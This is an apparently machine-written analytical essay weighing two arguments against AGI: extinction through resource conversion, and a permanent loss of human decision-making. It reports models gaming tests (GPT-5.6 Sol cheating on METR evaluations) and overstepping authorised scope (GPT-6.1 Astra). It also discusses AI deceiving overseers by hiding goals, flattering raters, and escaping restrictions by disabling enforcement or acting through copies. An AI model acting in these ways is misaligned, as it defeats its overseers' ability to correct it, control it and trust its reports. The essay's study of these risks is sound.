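# Two arguments against artificial general intelligence: human extinction and the loss of human decision-making

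## The two outcomes and the terms needed to discuss them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. People who think these companies should stop tend to warn of one of two outcomes. The first is that a machine indifferent to human beings would use up what they need to live. The second is that a machine trying to help people would come to plan their lives for them, and they could never regain control of those decisions.

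In the first outcome, a company gives an AGI the goal of producing as much computing power as possible, and the system escapes the company's control. It builds chip factories and solar fields over farmland and diverts rivers to cool them. It continues when people begin to starve because nothing in its goals gives their survival any weight, even though it doesn't hate them. This scenario is called *resource conversion*. Its most famous version is the paperclip maximiser, the machine in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

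The second outcome is *total algorithmic planning*, in which AI systems make the significant decisions in people's lives and people can no longer take back the power to make them. Suppose an AI system chose a thirty-year-old woman's job, flat and husband, and chose well. She is healthier and richer than her parents were. Her bank, her employer, her doctor and the courts all act on the system's recommendations. She decides that she would rather build boats, but the system predicts that she would regret it. As a result, she can't get a loan or a place in a workshop, and no office still has the power to overrule the prediction.

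### The terms

Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, an AGI could do many kinds of intellectual work, such as both accounting and chemistry, about as well as the people who now do those jobs. A *superintelligence* is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, as a chess engine is far better than a grandmaster at chess. Press coverage often conflates the two, as Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* does. The distinction matters because most people who fear extinction fear that superintelligence would cause it, so to argue against AGI they must also explain how it would lead to superintelligence. The usual explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

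A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. A father drives to work to earn a wage, and he wants the wage so that his children will be well. Their wellbeing is his final goal, and the wage is an instrumental one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on how such a disaster could happen, applies the distinction to machines, for which extra resources or continued operation could have instrumental value even if neither is a final goal. Whether they do depends on the system and its constraints. A machine's goals, in this sense, are the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, and having them implies neither consciousness nor hostility.

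An AI system is *aligned* when it has the goals that the people responsible for it intend it to have, and *misaligned* when it does not. Similarly, a shop owner may want customers who come back, while her assistant, who works on commission, wants today's sale. On most days both goals lead to the same behavior, so the difference may go unnoticed until the assistant sells a pensioner a warranty he will never use. Alignment is relative to somebody's intentions, so an aligned system is not necessarily kind, and one that shares all of a fraudster's goals is aligned with the fraudster. The second outcome requires a *benevolent* machine, one that has people's welfare among its final goals.

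*Control* is people's practical ability to stop, correct or redirect an AI system. Having the right to do so is not enough. A dog's owner has every right to call it back from the road, but if it doesn't come, she has no control over it. Control and alignment can each exist without the other. A tiger in a secure cage is under control although it shares none of its keeper's aims, and a dog that slips its lead and trots home is out of control but harmless.

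*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own reasons and without external control. A man who turns down a better-paid job to live near his sister exercises autonomy, even if a careers adviser with all the facts would have chosen differently. Philosophers disagree about what else autonomy requires. Engineers also apply the word to machines, and Sienicki and Sienicki use it to mean how far a system can select and carry out actions with limited human intervention. From here on, this report uses the word only for people. *Delegation* is letting an AI system make a decision that a person or an institution would otherwise make. It is similar to handing a tax return to an accountant, where the taxpayer keeps control as long as she can take the papers elsewhere next year.

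### Three end states

Samuel Marks, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on how people can supervise very capable systems, wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes the post. The words in brackets annoyed the sceptic Benthall (2026), who asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* what is similarly bad to extinction. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, an exposure (the valuable thing that could be lost) and that thing's vulnerability to the hazard. He points out that a machine that kills everyone and a machine that dominates everyone threaten different exposures, so an argument about one does not apply to the other.

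Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three end states. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, so a disaster that killed billions but left a few inhabited valleys would not count. Irreversible collapse of civilisation means that people survive but have permanently lost the ability to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of regaining it. People in this last state may be numerous and rich. The three states can overlap and need not occur in a particular order, but none implies the next, since a ruined economy can recover and a fallen civilisation can leave survivors.

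Extinction is necessarily permanent, but disempowerment need not be, and whether it counts as a catastrophe depends almost entirely on whether people can undo it. A patient under anaesthetic has no say over anything for three hours, but nobody considers this a great harm, because she wakes up. The harm from a temporary loss of influence is limited to what goes wrong in the meantime, while a permanent loss also takes away every later choice, including the choice to correct the mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe the gradual route as a sequence in which AI systems receive authority over consequential decisions, people's agency erodes, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and only then does the disempowerment become permanent. Delegation alone is only the first step, since people constantly hand over decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, replace the decision-maker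 or revoke the arrangement.

Anyone who predicts the second outcome therefore has to show that the loss of influence would be permanent, which means explaining why nobody could later reverse the dependence on AI. Heavy dependence at some date is evidence only of low influence at that date. Formal powers are weak evidence either way, because a parliament can keep voting after its votes have stopped changing anything.

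Total algorithmic planning goes further than the third end state, disempowerment. As Sienicki and Sienicki use the term, disempowerment concerns humanity's collective course, whereas total algorithmic planning also covers individual lives. Under such planning, the woman who wants to build boats has lost control over her own life that a citizen of a well-run dictatorship might still have.

The distinction also affects how one counts risk. Write *E* for any of the three end states and *C* for a civilisation-scale catastrophe brought about through AI. Then

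*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* and *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*).

Estimating the chance of a great disaster, and then the chance of failing to recover from it, gives only the first term. The second term includes gradual disempowerment that happens without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that nobody may drop the second term without explicitly assuming that it is zero.

Surveys also blur the distinction between the two outcomes. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, says the median surveyed researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey with the same median and quartiles of 1% and 25%, but it asked about "extinction or extreme disempowerment", so a respondent could answer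 10% while expecting nobody to die.

### The combined argument

Put together, the two warnings form a dilemma.

1. An AGI will either lack concern for people or have it.
2. If it lacks concern for people, it will take what they need to live, and they will die.
3. If it has concern for people, it will run their lives, and they will be unable to take their decisions back.
4. Both outcomes are bad enough that nobody should build a machine that leads to either.
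5. So nobody should pursue AGI.

Each step can be disputed, and the sections below cover them in turn. The two scenarios rest on different assumptions about the machine's goals and how it comes to be in charge.

| Scenario | The machine's goals | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Resource conversion | Indifferent to people | The machine takes control by force |
| Total algorithmic planning | Benevolent towards people | People give control away |

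"By force" covers hacking and deception as well as weapons. If AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will, this is usually called a *takeover*. *Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose their influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a takeover.

### The warnings of 2026 and the first replies

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate, though he didn't call it fake. He thought it could not withstand the pressure of a race in which each company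 expects a less careful rival to win if it stops.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon similarly told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon gave the figure with a deadline of 2030, six years earlier than Hubinger's.

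Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists warnings that came before either man's, including Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 and a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. Coxon's posts drew over 100 million views, while a nearly identical 2024 post announcing a resignation from OpenAI drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg doesn't treat this larger audience as support for the claim, because repetition can spread a false belief as well as it spreads a true one.

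By November some warnings had become more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of an overthrow of the government. The magazine calls such a short timetable an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of years, and notes that many of their premises remain hotly contested.

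Some of the first replies questioned the motives behind the posts. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, though shocked by the posts, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", as International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That answers the charge in his own case, but not for people who still hold shares. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at these companies sincerely hold the fear but rejects it. He writes that even if a superintelligent machine had a motive, somebody would still have to explain how it would annihilate the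 entire species, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the doomsday arguments to Gulf News as "sci-fi".

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. This is closer to the second outcome than to the first, except that the controllers he has in mind are human.

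The percentages are personal judgements, and Hubinger presented his as one. Hinton calls 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, a remark Harford (2026) discusses in *The problem with P(doom)*. The normal way to test forecasters is to set a measurable event and a deadline and then wait, but this works badly for human extinction. Other methods give different estimates. Harford cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%. In 2023, according to The Irish Times, one group of nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a study with 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The differences in events and deadlines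 explain some of the gap, but surely not all of it.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, calls such figures "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, though he wants governments to regulate AI anyway. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case at length in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026. They accept forecasting in general but object that these particular numbers have no validated model or method behind them, and that policymakers will read them as if they did. That is a good reason to give Hubinger's 10% little weight as a measurement, but not a reason to think the true risk is small.

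*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests are not a random sample of experts. It found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and 87 optimistic ones. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. For instance, LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what the technology can do today, but they disagree about how fast its capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

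## The resource-conversion argument and its premise about goals

Much of the disagreement about causes concerns what a very capable machine would be trying to do. In the resource-conversion argument, the machine's goal takes no account of people. The standard example is a machine that makes paperclips.

### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals. The machine's only aim is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories and then begins converting space as well.

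Press articles filled in the steps in 2014, when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the Cambridge existential-risk research centre CSER, describes a machine that starts by collecting paperclips and then improves its own algorithm, because being smarter would get it more of them. Once it is smart enough, it invents new technologies and builds its own factories. People might switch the machine off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and Bostrom said in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) that it "might get rid of humans right away" for this reason. Even people who posed no threat would occupy land and contain atoms that the machine could use.

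The machine in this story never malfunctions. Every step it takes raises the expected number of paperclips, and a more intelligent machine would take the same steps faster.

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom used paperclips as an arbitrary example, not a prediction, to illustrate his claim that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. He concluded that the choice of a superintelligence's first goal is of the utmost importance, since the machine would resist any later attempt to change it. But he also thought that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, and that the overall risk was lowest if people built it "with great care, as soon as possible". Opponents of AGI who cite the paperclip maximiser are therefore using it for a purpose he didn't intend. In the same paper he mentioned a subtler failure, a false utopia that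 looks desirable beforehand but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to their flourishing. That is much closer to the loss of human decision-making than to extinction.

In another version of the story, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, someone gives a machine the respectable goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. The problem is hard and more computing power would help, so the machine might convert all available mass into what LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* calls computronium, the most efficient possible computing material. This version is in one way more worrying than the original. A cautious engineer might hesitate over a paperclip maximiser because its goal obviously uses up metal. The danger is harder to notice when the goal is a proof, which needs almost no material itself, because the machine would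 use up the planet only as a means of finding it.

### The argument as four premises

Both stories are easy to follow, but it's hard to tell exactly which assumptions they depend on. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson set out the reasoning as four premises in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024). They claim that their version of the argument is representative, but not that it is the best one.

1. Any realistic attempt to specify human values fully will be imperfect. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that are very hard to define in terms of fundamental physics.
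2. Without further constraints, an imperfectly specified goal gives a machine reasons to disrupt its environment, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources.
3. Disruption taken to the extreme would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People would also object to disruption they could survive, which might give the machine a reason to get rid of them first.
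4. Restrictions on what the machine may do will, by default, fail against a sufficiently powerful agent.

Under the fourth premise they list four ways around a restriction. The machine could act through people and institutions (A4.1), act through tools or copies of itself (A4.2), disable whatever enforces the restriction (A4.3), or do something its designers hadn't foreseen (A4.4). In their notation, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or", the argument is

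A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ (A4.1 ∨ A4.2 ∨ A4.3 ∨ A4.4).

A critic can therefore defeat the argument by refuting any one of the first three premises. To refute the fourth, the critic has to rule out every escape route, because the machine needs only one.

Kovarik and colleagues call the argument's conclusion Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. The ordinary Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a hospital pays its managers a bonus for short waits in the emergency department, they can leave patients outside in the ambulance until a doctor is free, which improves the recorded waiting times without helping the patients. The extinction-level version is that almost any goal specification leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme.

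The words "to the extreme" make this claim weaker than it sounds. It describes the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and leaves open whether any real machine could get near that limit. LeCun could accept it and still think that fears of a takeover are overblown. A forecast would need a quantitative version, which Kovarik and colleagues don't offer, with an estimate of how much optimisation it takes before people start dying and how that amount depends on the goal.

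They take no position on whether the weak version is true, and they suspect that existing scientific methods can't settle it. A direct experiment is out of the question, and less direct ones still tend to require powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real. That leaves theory, and they illustrate the problem with it through a disagreement about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and is sure it will land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. No model in which the Moon stands still can settle this, however precise it is, because it leaves out the motion that Bob's objection depends on.

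A model of extinction by AI can fail in the same way, so Kovarik and colleagues work out what it would have to contain.

- It can't treat human values as basic building blocks. A toy world in which the machine has two buttons, "help" and "harm", is uninformative because it assumes away the difficulty of saying what harm is.
- The machine must be able to take apart virtually anything in the modelled world.
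- Some of the possible outcomes must represent human extinction.
- At least one of the four escape routes must be open.
- The modeller must have at least tried to make the model resemble reality.

A rigorous proof also requires experts to find the machine's near-optimal strategies and show that they are near-optimal. Each of the other conditions makes this harder. The real world meets all of them, but nobody can solve it. Experts can solve some variants of poker, but those games don't include actions such as dismantling the table. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that science might be unable to tell whether AI will cause human extinction, although they leave open the possibility of splitting the question into smaller ones and studying those separately.

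Extinction by AI has not been demonstrated, but that gives sceptics little support, since a demonstration would probably be missing even if the danger were real. The amount of evidence bearing on each premise varies a good deal, and the premise about goals has attracted the most.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is a reply to a common first reaction to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it. The name comes from the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't determine its position along the other. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple mind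 couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and on that definition the thesis is hard to deny. A doctor and a poisoner can both know exactly how much of a drug will stop a heart, but that knowledge doesn't determine what either of them does with it. David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, learning alone would not give a machine new goals. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit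 thought this man irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, including arranging for all his operations to take place on Tuesdays.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on this reading but object to how people use it. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. The first is about *general* intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal without reflecting on it. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

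Müller and Cannon consider whether one meaning of intelligence could serve for both premises. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone raised to count grains of sand might one day decide that it was no way to spend a life, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a far more intelligent machine couldn't decide the same about making paperclips. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, they don't see how it would become a threat to the human species. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go better than any human being but has no knowledge of anything beyond the board. They do accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

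I think there is a kind of machine between their two cases, one that can reason about every subject, including its own goals, and still have no reason to change those goals. Rejecting a goal on reflection requires some standard to judge it by. The sand-counter who gives up cares about other things, such as her friends or avoiding boredom, and counting sand serves those badly. A machine with a single top goal would have no other standard. If it considered whether to keep making paperclips, it would decide by working out which choice led to more paperclips. Bostrom made this point in 2003 and added that it need not apply to people, who have competing drives and may have no top goal.

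Müller and Cannon cite human beings as evidence that intelligent agents revise their goals, but humans, unlike the paperclip maximiser, don't have one clear and fixed top goal, so their example doesn't show that the maximiser would revise its own. This reply works only for machines with such a goal, and nobody has shown that an AGI would have one. A system that learned from billions of pages of human writing might be more like the sand-counter, with many conflicting considerations.

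The orthogonality thesis also can't show that a bad goal is likely. Cooper (2022) complains that people conflate three claims. The first is that an intelligent machine could in theory have almost any motivation, so nobody can take its friendliness for granted, which is trivially defensible. The second is that there's a substantial chance of an unfriendly machine, which is plausible but needs an argument. The third is that intelligence and motivation will have almost no relationship, so an aligned machine is extremely unlikely. Someone who establishes the first and then talks as if they had established the third makes the danger look greater than the argument supports.

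Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and implies nothing about how easy it is to give a superintelligence a particular goal. But elsewhere in the same paper he claims that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. This was reasonable if one expected programmers to write the goal down. Companies now train their systems on enormous amounts of human text and then reward the behaviour they like, and it's not obvious which goals are easy to instil that way.

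The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts something like the orthogonality thesis and finds it reassuring. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes his remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thinks that the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in certain primates, so a machine that never went through natural selection has no reason to have it. This is a fair answer to films about vengeful robots. It doesn't touch the paperclip maximiser, which has no urge to dominate anybody and would take the land simply because paperclip factories have to stand somewhere. (Whether machines with ordinary goals would pursue power as a means is the question of instrumental convergence.)

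### Two ways to get the wrong goal

The practical question, then, is which goals training produces. Researchers have described two ways training can go wrong. Thorstad (2026) gives examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, but doubts that they support the fear of extinction.

*Reward misspecification* means that the trainers reward something other than what they want. In one experiment, an agent earned its reward by keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering them.

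*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when trainers reward the right thing but the agent learns to pursue something else that accompanied it during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It also developed the goal of collecting keys, which did no harm as long as it needed them to open chests. When the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

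The trainers could have fixed the tomato problem by writing a better reward. In the chest example, the reward was already right, and they needed a wider range of training environments instead. The first premise of Kovarik and colleagues is that people can't specify their values perfectly, but a machine might learn the wrong goal even if they could.

A natural remedy is to let people correct the machine as it goes along instead of writing down its goals. AI companies do a version of this when they train models on human ratings of their answers. Kovarik and colleagues regard the approach as promising but point out that the correction process can itself become the target. A system trained this way may learn to maximise people's approval over the long run, which it can do through flattery and other means that have little to do with being helpful.

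It can also be hard to tell that anything has gone wrong, as with the key collector, which looked fine until keys became plentiful. Thorstad cites work from 2025 according to which even current systems remain difficult to interpret, and he grants that a system with misaligned goals might have an incentive to hide them.

### Bounded and unbounded goals

A machine told to make "as many paperclips as possible" can never make enough, so an obvious solution is to ask for a fixed number. A goal is *unbounded* if a machine can always achieve more of it, and *bounded* if the machine can achieve it completely. A machine told to make 100 paperclips would seem to have no use for the Earth after making the hundredth.

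Bostrom argues, in a footnote about a machine told to make 32, that this may not work. Suppose that the machine's utility is 1 if there are 100 good paperclips and 0 if there aren't, and that it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If *p* is the probability, by the machine's own estimate, that the 100 paperclips exist, then its expected utility is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

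So the machine maximises its own certainty. Suppose that after one count *p* is 0.999. Counting again would raise *p* to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009, while stopping would gain nothing, so the machine counts again. Then it builds a more accurate scale, a second scale in case the first is faulty, and perhaps a fence to keep out thieves. Because *p* never quite reaches 1, there is always more to do. The goal limits the number of paperclips but not the resources the machine can use to make sure of them.

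Bostrom's machine behaves like this only if the extra checks carry no penalty. If the designers add a penalty of 0.001 for each check, the second count gains the machine 0.0009 but loses it 0.001, so it puts the lid on the box and stops. *Superintelligence 12* lists other goals that give a machine little reason for large investments, such as goals with a short time horizon and goals that need few resources. A designer could also tell the machine that 99% certainty is good enough. Some of the guide's readers pointed out in the comments that people constantly settle for good enough because they don't have time to find the best option.

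All of these have gaps. A penalty for using electricity won't protect a river if the machine can use water without penalty. A machine that needs only 99% certainty has no reason to prefer an extreme plan, but it could still choose one, since seizing a paperclip factory would also bring it to 99%. Still, I think bounded goals remove more of the danger than the example of the recounting machine would lead us to expect. That machine single-mindedly maximises expected utility and faces no penalty for anything it uses, and Thorstad notes that it may be wrong to model artificial agents as maximisers of this kind.

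A more ordinary worry is that people won't want to set bounded goals. Most companies want higher profits or better drugs, with no fixed amount in mind, and a government that feared a rival would want more computing power than the rival had, however much that was. A machine that stops at a fixed point is less useful to them than one that carries on. Even if bounded goals are safer, that may not help much if the people paying for the machines ask for unbounded ones.

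One reader of the guide had a simpler suggestion, which was to tell the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The reader argued that if the machine can't correctly understand the part about not killing anyone, there is no reason to expect it to understand "make ten paperclips". This was an aside in a comment thread in 2014, but it has since become one of the main objections to the whole argument.

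### How misaligned a machine would have to be

A simpler objection, about degree, comes before that one. Every real machine will be misaligned to some extent, because nobody's goals match anybody else's exactly. Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The system is strictly speaking misaligned, and it might encourage people to drink green tea, but it's hard to picture it disempowering humanity for that purpose. So the claim that we will build misaligned machines may well be true without supporting the claim that such machines will destroy us.

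Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment severe enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the machine treats some types of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of success at that goal outweighs the disvalue of human disempowerment.

It helps to write this as an inequality. Let *D* be how bad the machine's goals rate the disempowerment of humanity, and let *G* be the most that it could gain for its other goals by bringing that about. It has a reason to go ahead when

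*G* > *D*.

Underweighting means that *D* is too small, and swamping means that *G* is too large. Swamping can happen even in a machine that seems to have a fairly strong regard for people, such as one that considers the disempowerment of humanity as bad as the loss of a trillion paperclips. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams and a paperclip weighs about one gram, but a trillion is only 10¹². If every paperclip counts for as much as the one before, *G* would exceed *D* many times over for a machine that could use even a tiny fraction of the planet.

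If a machine's goal is bounded, so that the total value of its paperclips can't exceed some ceiling lower than *D*, no quantity of paperclips can make the trade worthwhile. Swamping is therefore a danger mainly with machines whose goals are unbounded or have a very high ceiling.

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect either kind of misalignment. He writes that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the required degree, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. He expects misgeneralisation to become narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of environments, much as it does in people. He seems to me clearly right about the burden of proof. A simple agent's failure is evidence that goals can go wrong, but it is very weak evidence about how far wrong they go in a system that can hold a conversation.

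One reply is that small mistakes in a machine's goals can have large consequences. Kovarik and colleagues describe work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that formalises the idea that leaving some human preferences out of a machine's goals can prove catastrophic once the machine uses resources optimally. Leaving something out is different from giving it slightly the wrong weight. An architect who cares a little too little about daylight will design a gloomy house, but one who has never heard of plumbing will design a house that nobody can live in, even if everything else is right. A machine gives zero weight to anything its goals omit, so no amount of harm to that thing will count against a plan.

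Whether training gives a system the wrong weights for human values or leaves some values out is an empirical question. A system trained on human writing seems unlikely to miss the value of human survival, since people write about it often, in wills, laws and thrillers. A less conspicuous value would be easier to miss. One might be people's wish to make their own decisions, even when they make them badly, and a machine that missed that would be dangerous in a different way.

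### Understanding a value and acting on it

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the biomedical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to run drug trials. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are much less prone to such mistakes because they have a good grasp of morality and of what people mean by their instructions. Thorstad, who reports their view, tested Russell's story on GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and it produced reasonable approaches. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, its answer was no,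 on the grounds that the goal was to save lives and end suffering.

I think this refutes much of the original story. The paperclip maximiser and the cancer machine, like the genie who grants a wish to the letter, frighten people because they are enormously intelligent yet completely fail to understand what people meant. A language model can use the word "happiness" properly without anyone first defining it in terms of fundamental physics. The reason Kovarik and colleagues give for their first premise is therefore weaker than it would have been for a machine whose goals somebody has to write out as code.

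Long before there were chatbots, defenders of the argument had answered the objection that such a smart machine would surely know what we meant. *Superintelligence 12* replies that the machine would know, but doing what we meant wouldn't be its goal. A con man may understand his victim's hopes better than her children do, and he uses that understanding to empty her bank account. By the same reasoning, a machine could explain flawlessly why it's wrong to infect people with tumours and not be moved by the reasons.

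GPT-4o's answer can't settle which kind of machine it is, because a deceptive system would have given the same answer. Thorstad largely concedes the general point when he writes that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by saying so. The answer does show that the model didn't misunderstand him, which was the mistake in Russell's story.

However, the reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, which implies only that a machine could understand a value without caring about it. To show that catastrophe is likely, one would need some evidence that this happens in the machines people build. Companies reward their models for behaving well, as well as training them to describe good behaviour, and it would be strange if this had no effect on what the models' behaviour steers towards. It therefore makes more sense to look at what models do than at how they answer a philosopher's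 questions about tumours.

### The conduct of recent models

METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in its tests. It reported the cheating alongside its estimate of the model's time horizon, and didn't consider the figures robust. Cheating in such a test means getting the score without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. The agent with the bucket on its head had the same fault, but GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the most capable models of its day. The simple explanation for the agent's behaviour was that it had no idea what tomatoes were for. It's hard to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was equally unable to tell a solved problem from a rigged score. This counts against the hope that such faults will disappear as models come to understand more, and to that extent supports the reply to Goldstein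 and Kirk-Giannini.

Pursuing a high test score is still very different from pursuing a goal that would lead to extinction. A student who cheats in her exams has shown that she will give up some honesty for a better mark, but not that she would kill for one. In terms of the inequality, the finding suggests that the model's training put too little weight on following the rules. It leaves the weight on human lives unknown, because the tests involve no trade-off between the score and anybody's life. A test score is also a tightly bounded goal. Thorstad's rapid swamping requires the model to pursue something open-ended across all its tasks, and cheating on separate tests doesn't establish that.

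In the second case, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The release had been planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. For anyone worried about control, a model exceeding its authorised scope is more serious than cheating, because the fourth premise of Kovarik and colleagues is that restrictions won't hold.

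Overstepping is ambiguous evidence about a model's goals. A plumber who knocks a hole in the kitchen wall without asking has exceeded his scope, but he may have done it because he was keen to fix the customer's leak. A model can likewise overstep while pursuing exactly the goal its user gave it. That would still be a fault, and in a much more powerful system it could be a terrible one. But it is a different fault from indifference to whether people live or die, and the published account of the tests contains no sign of such indifference.

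The episode also gives sceptics some support. OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model to the public and was able to hold it back, which is roughly what one would hope to see if people were still in control. Even Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low. How reassuring this is depends on the quality of the tests, because a company can hold a model back only for faults it has found.

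## Whether an AGI would seek power whatever its goals

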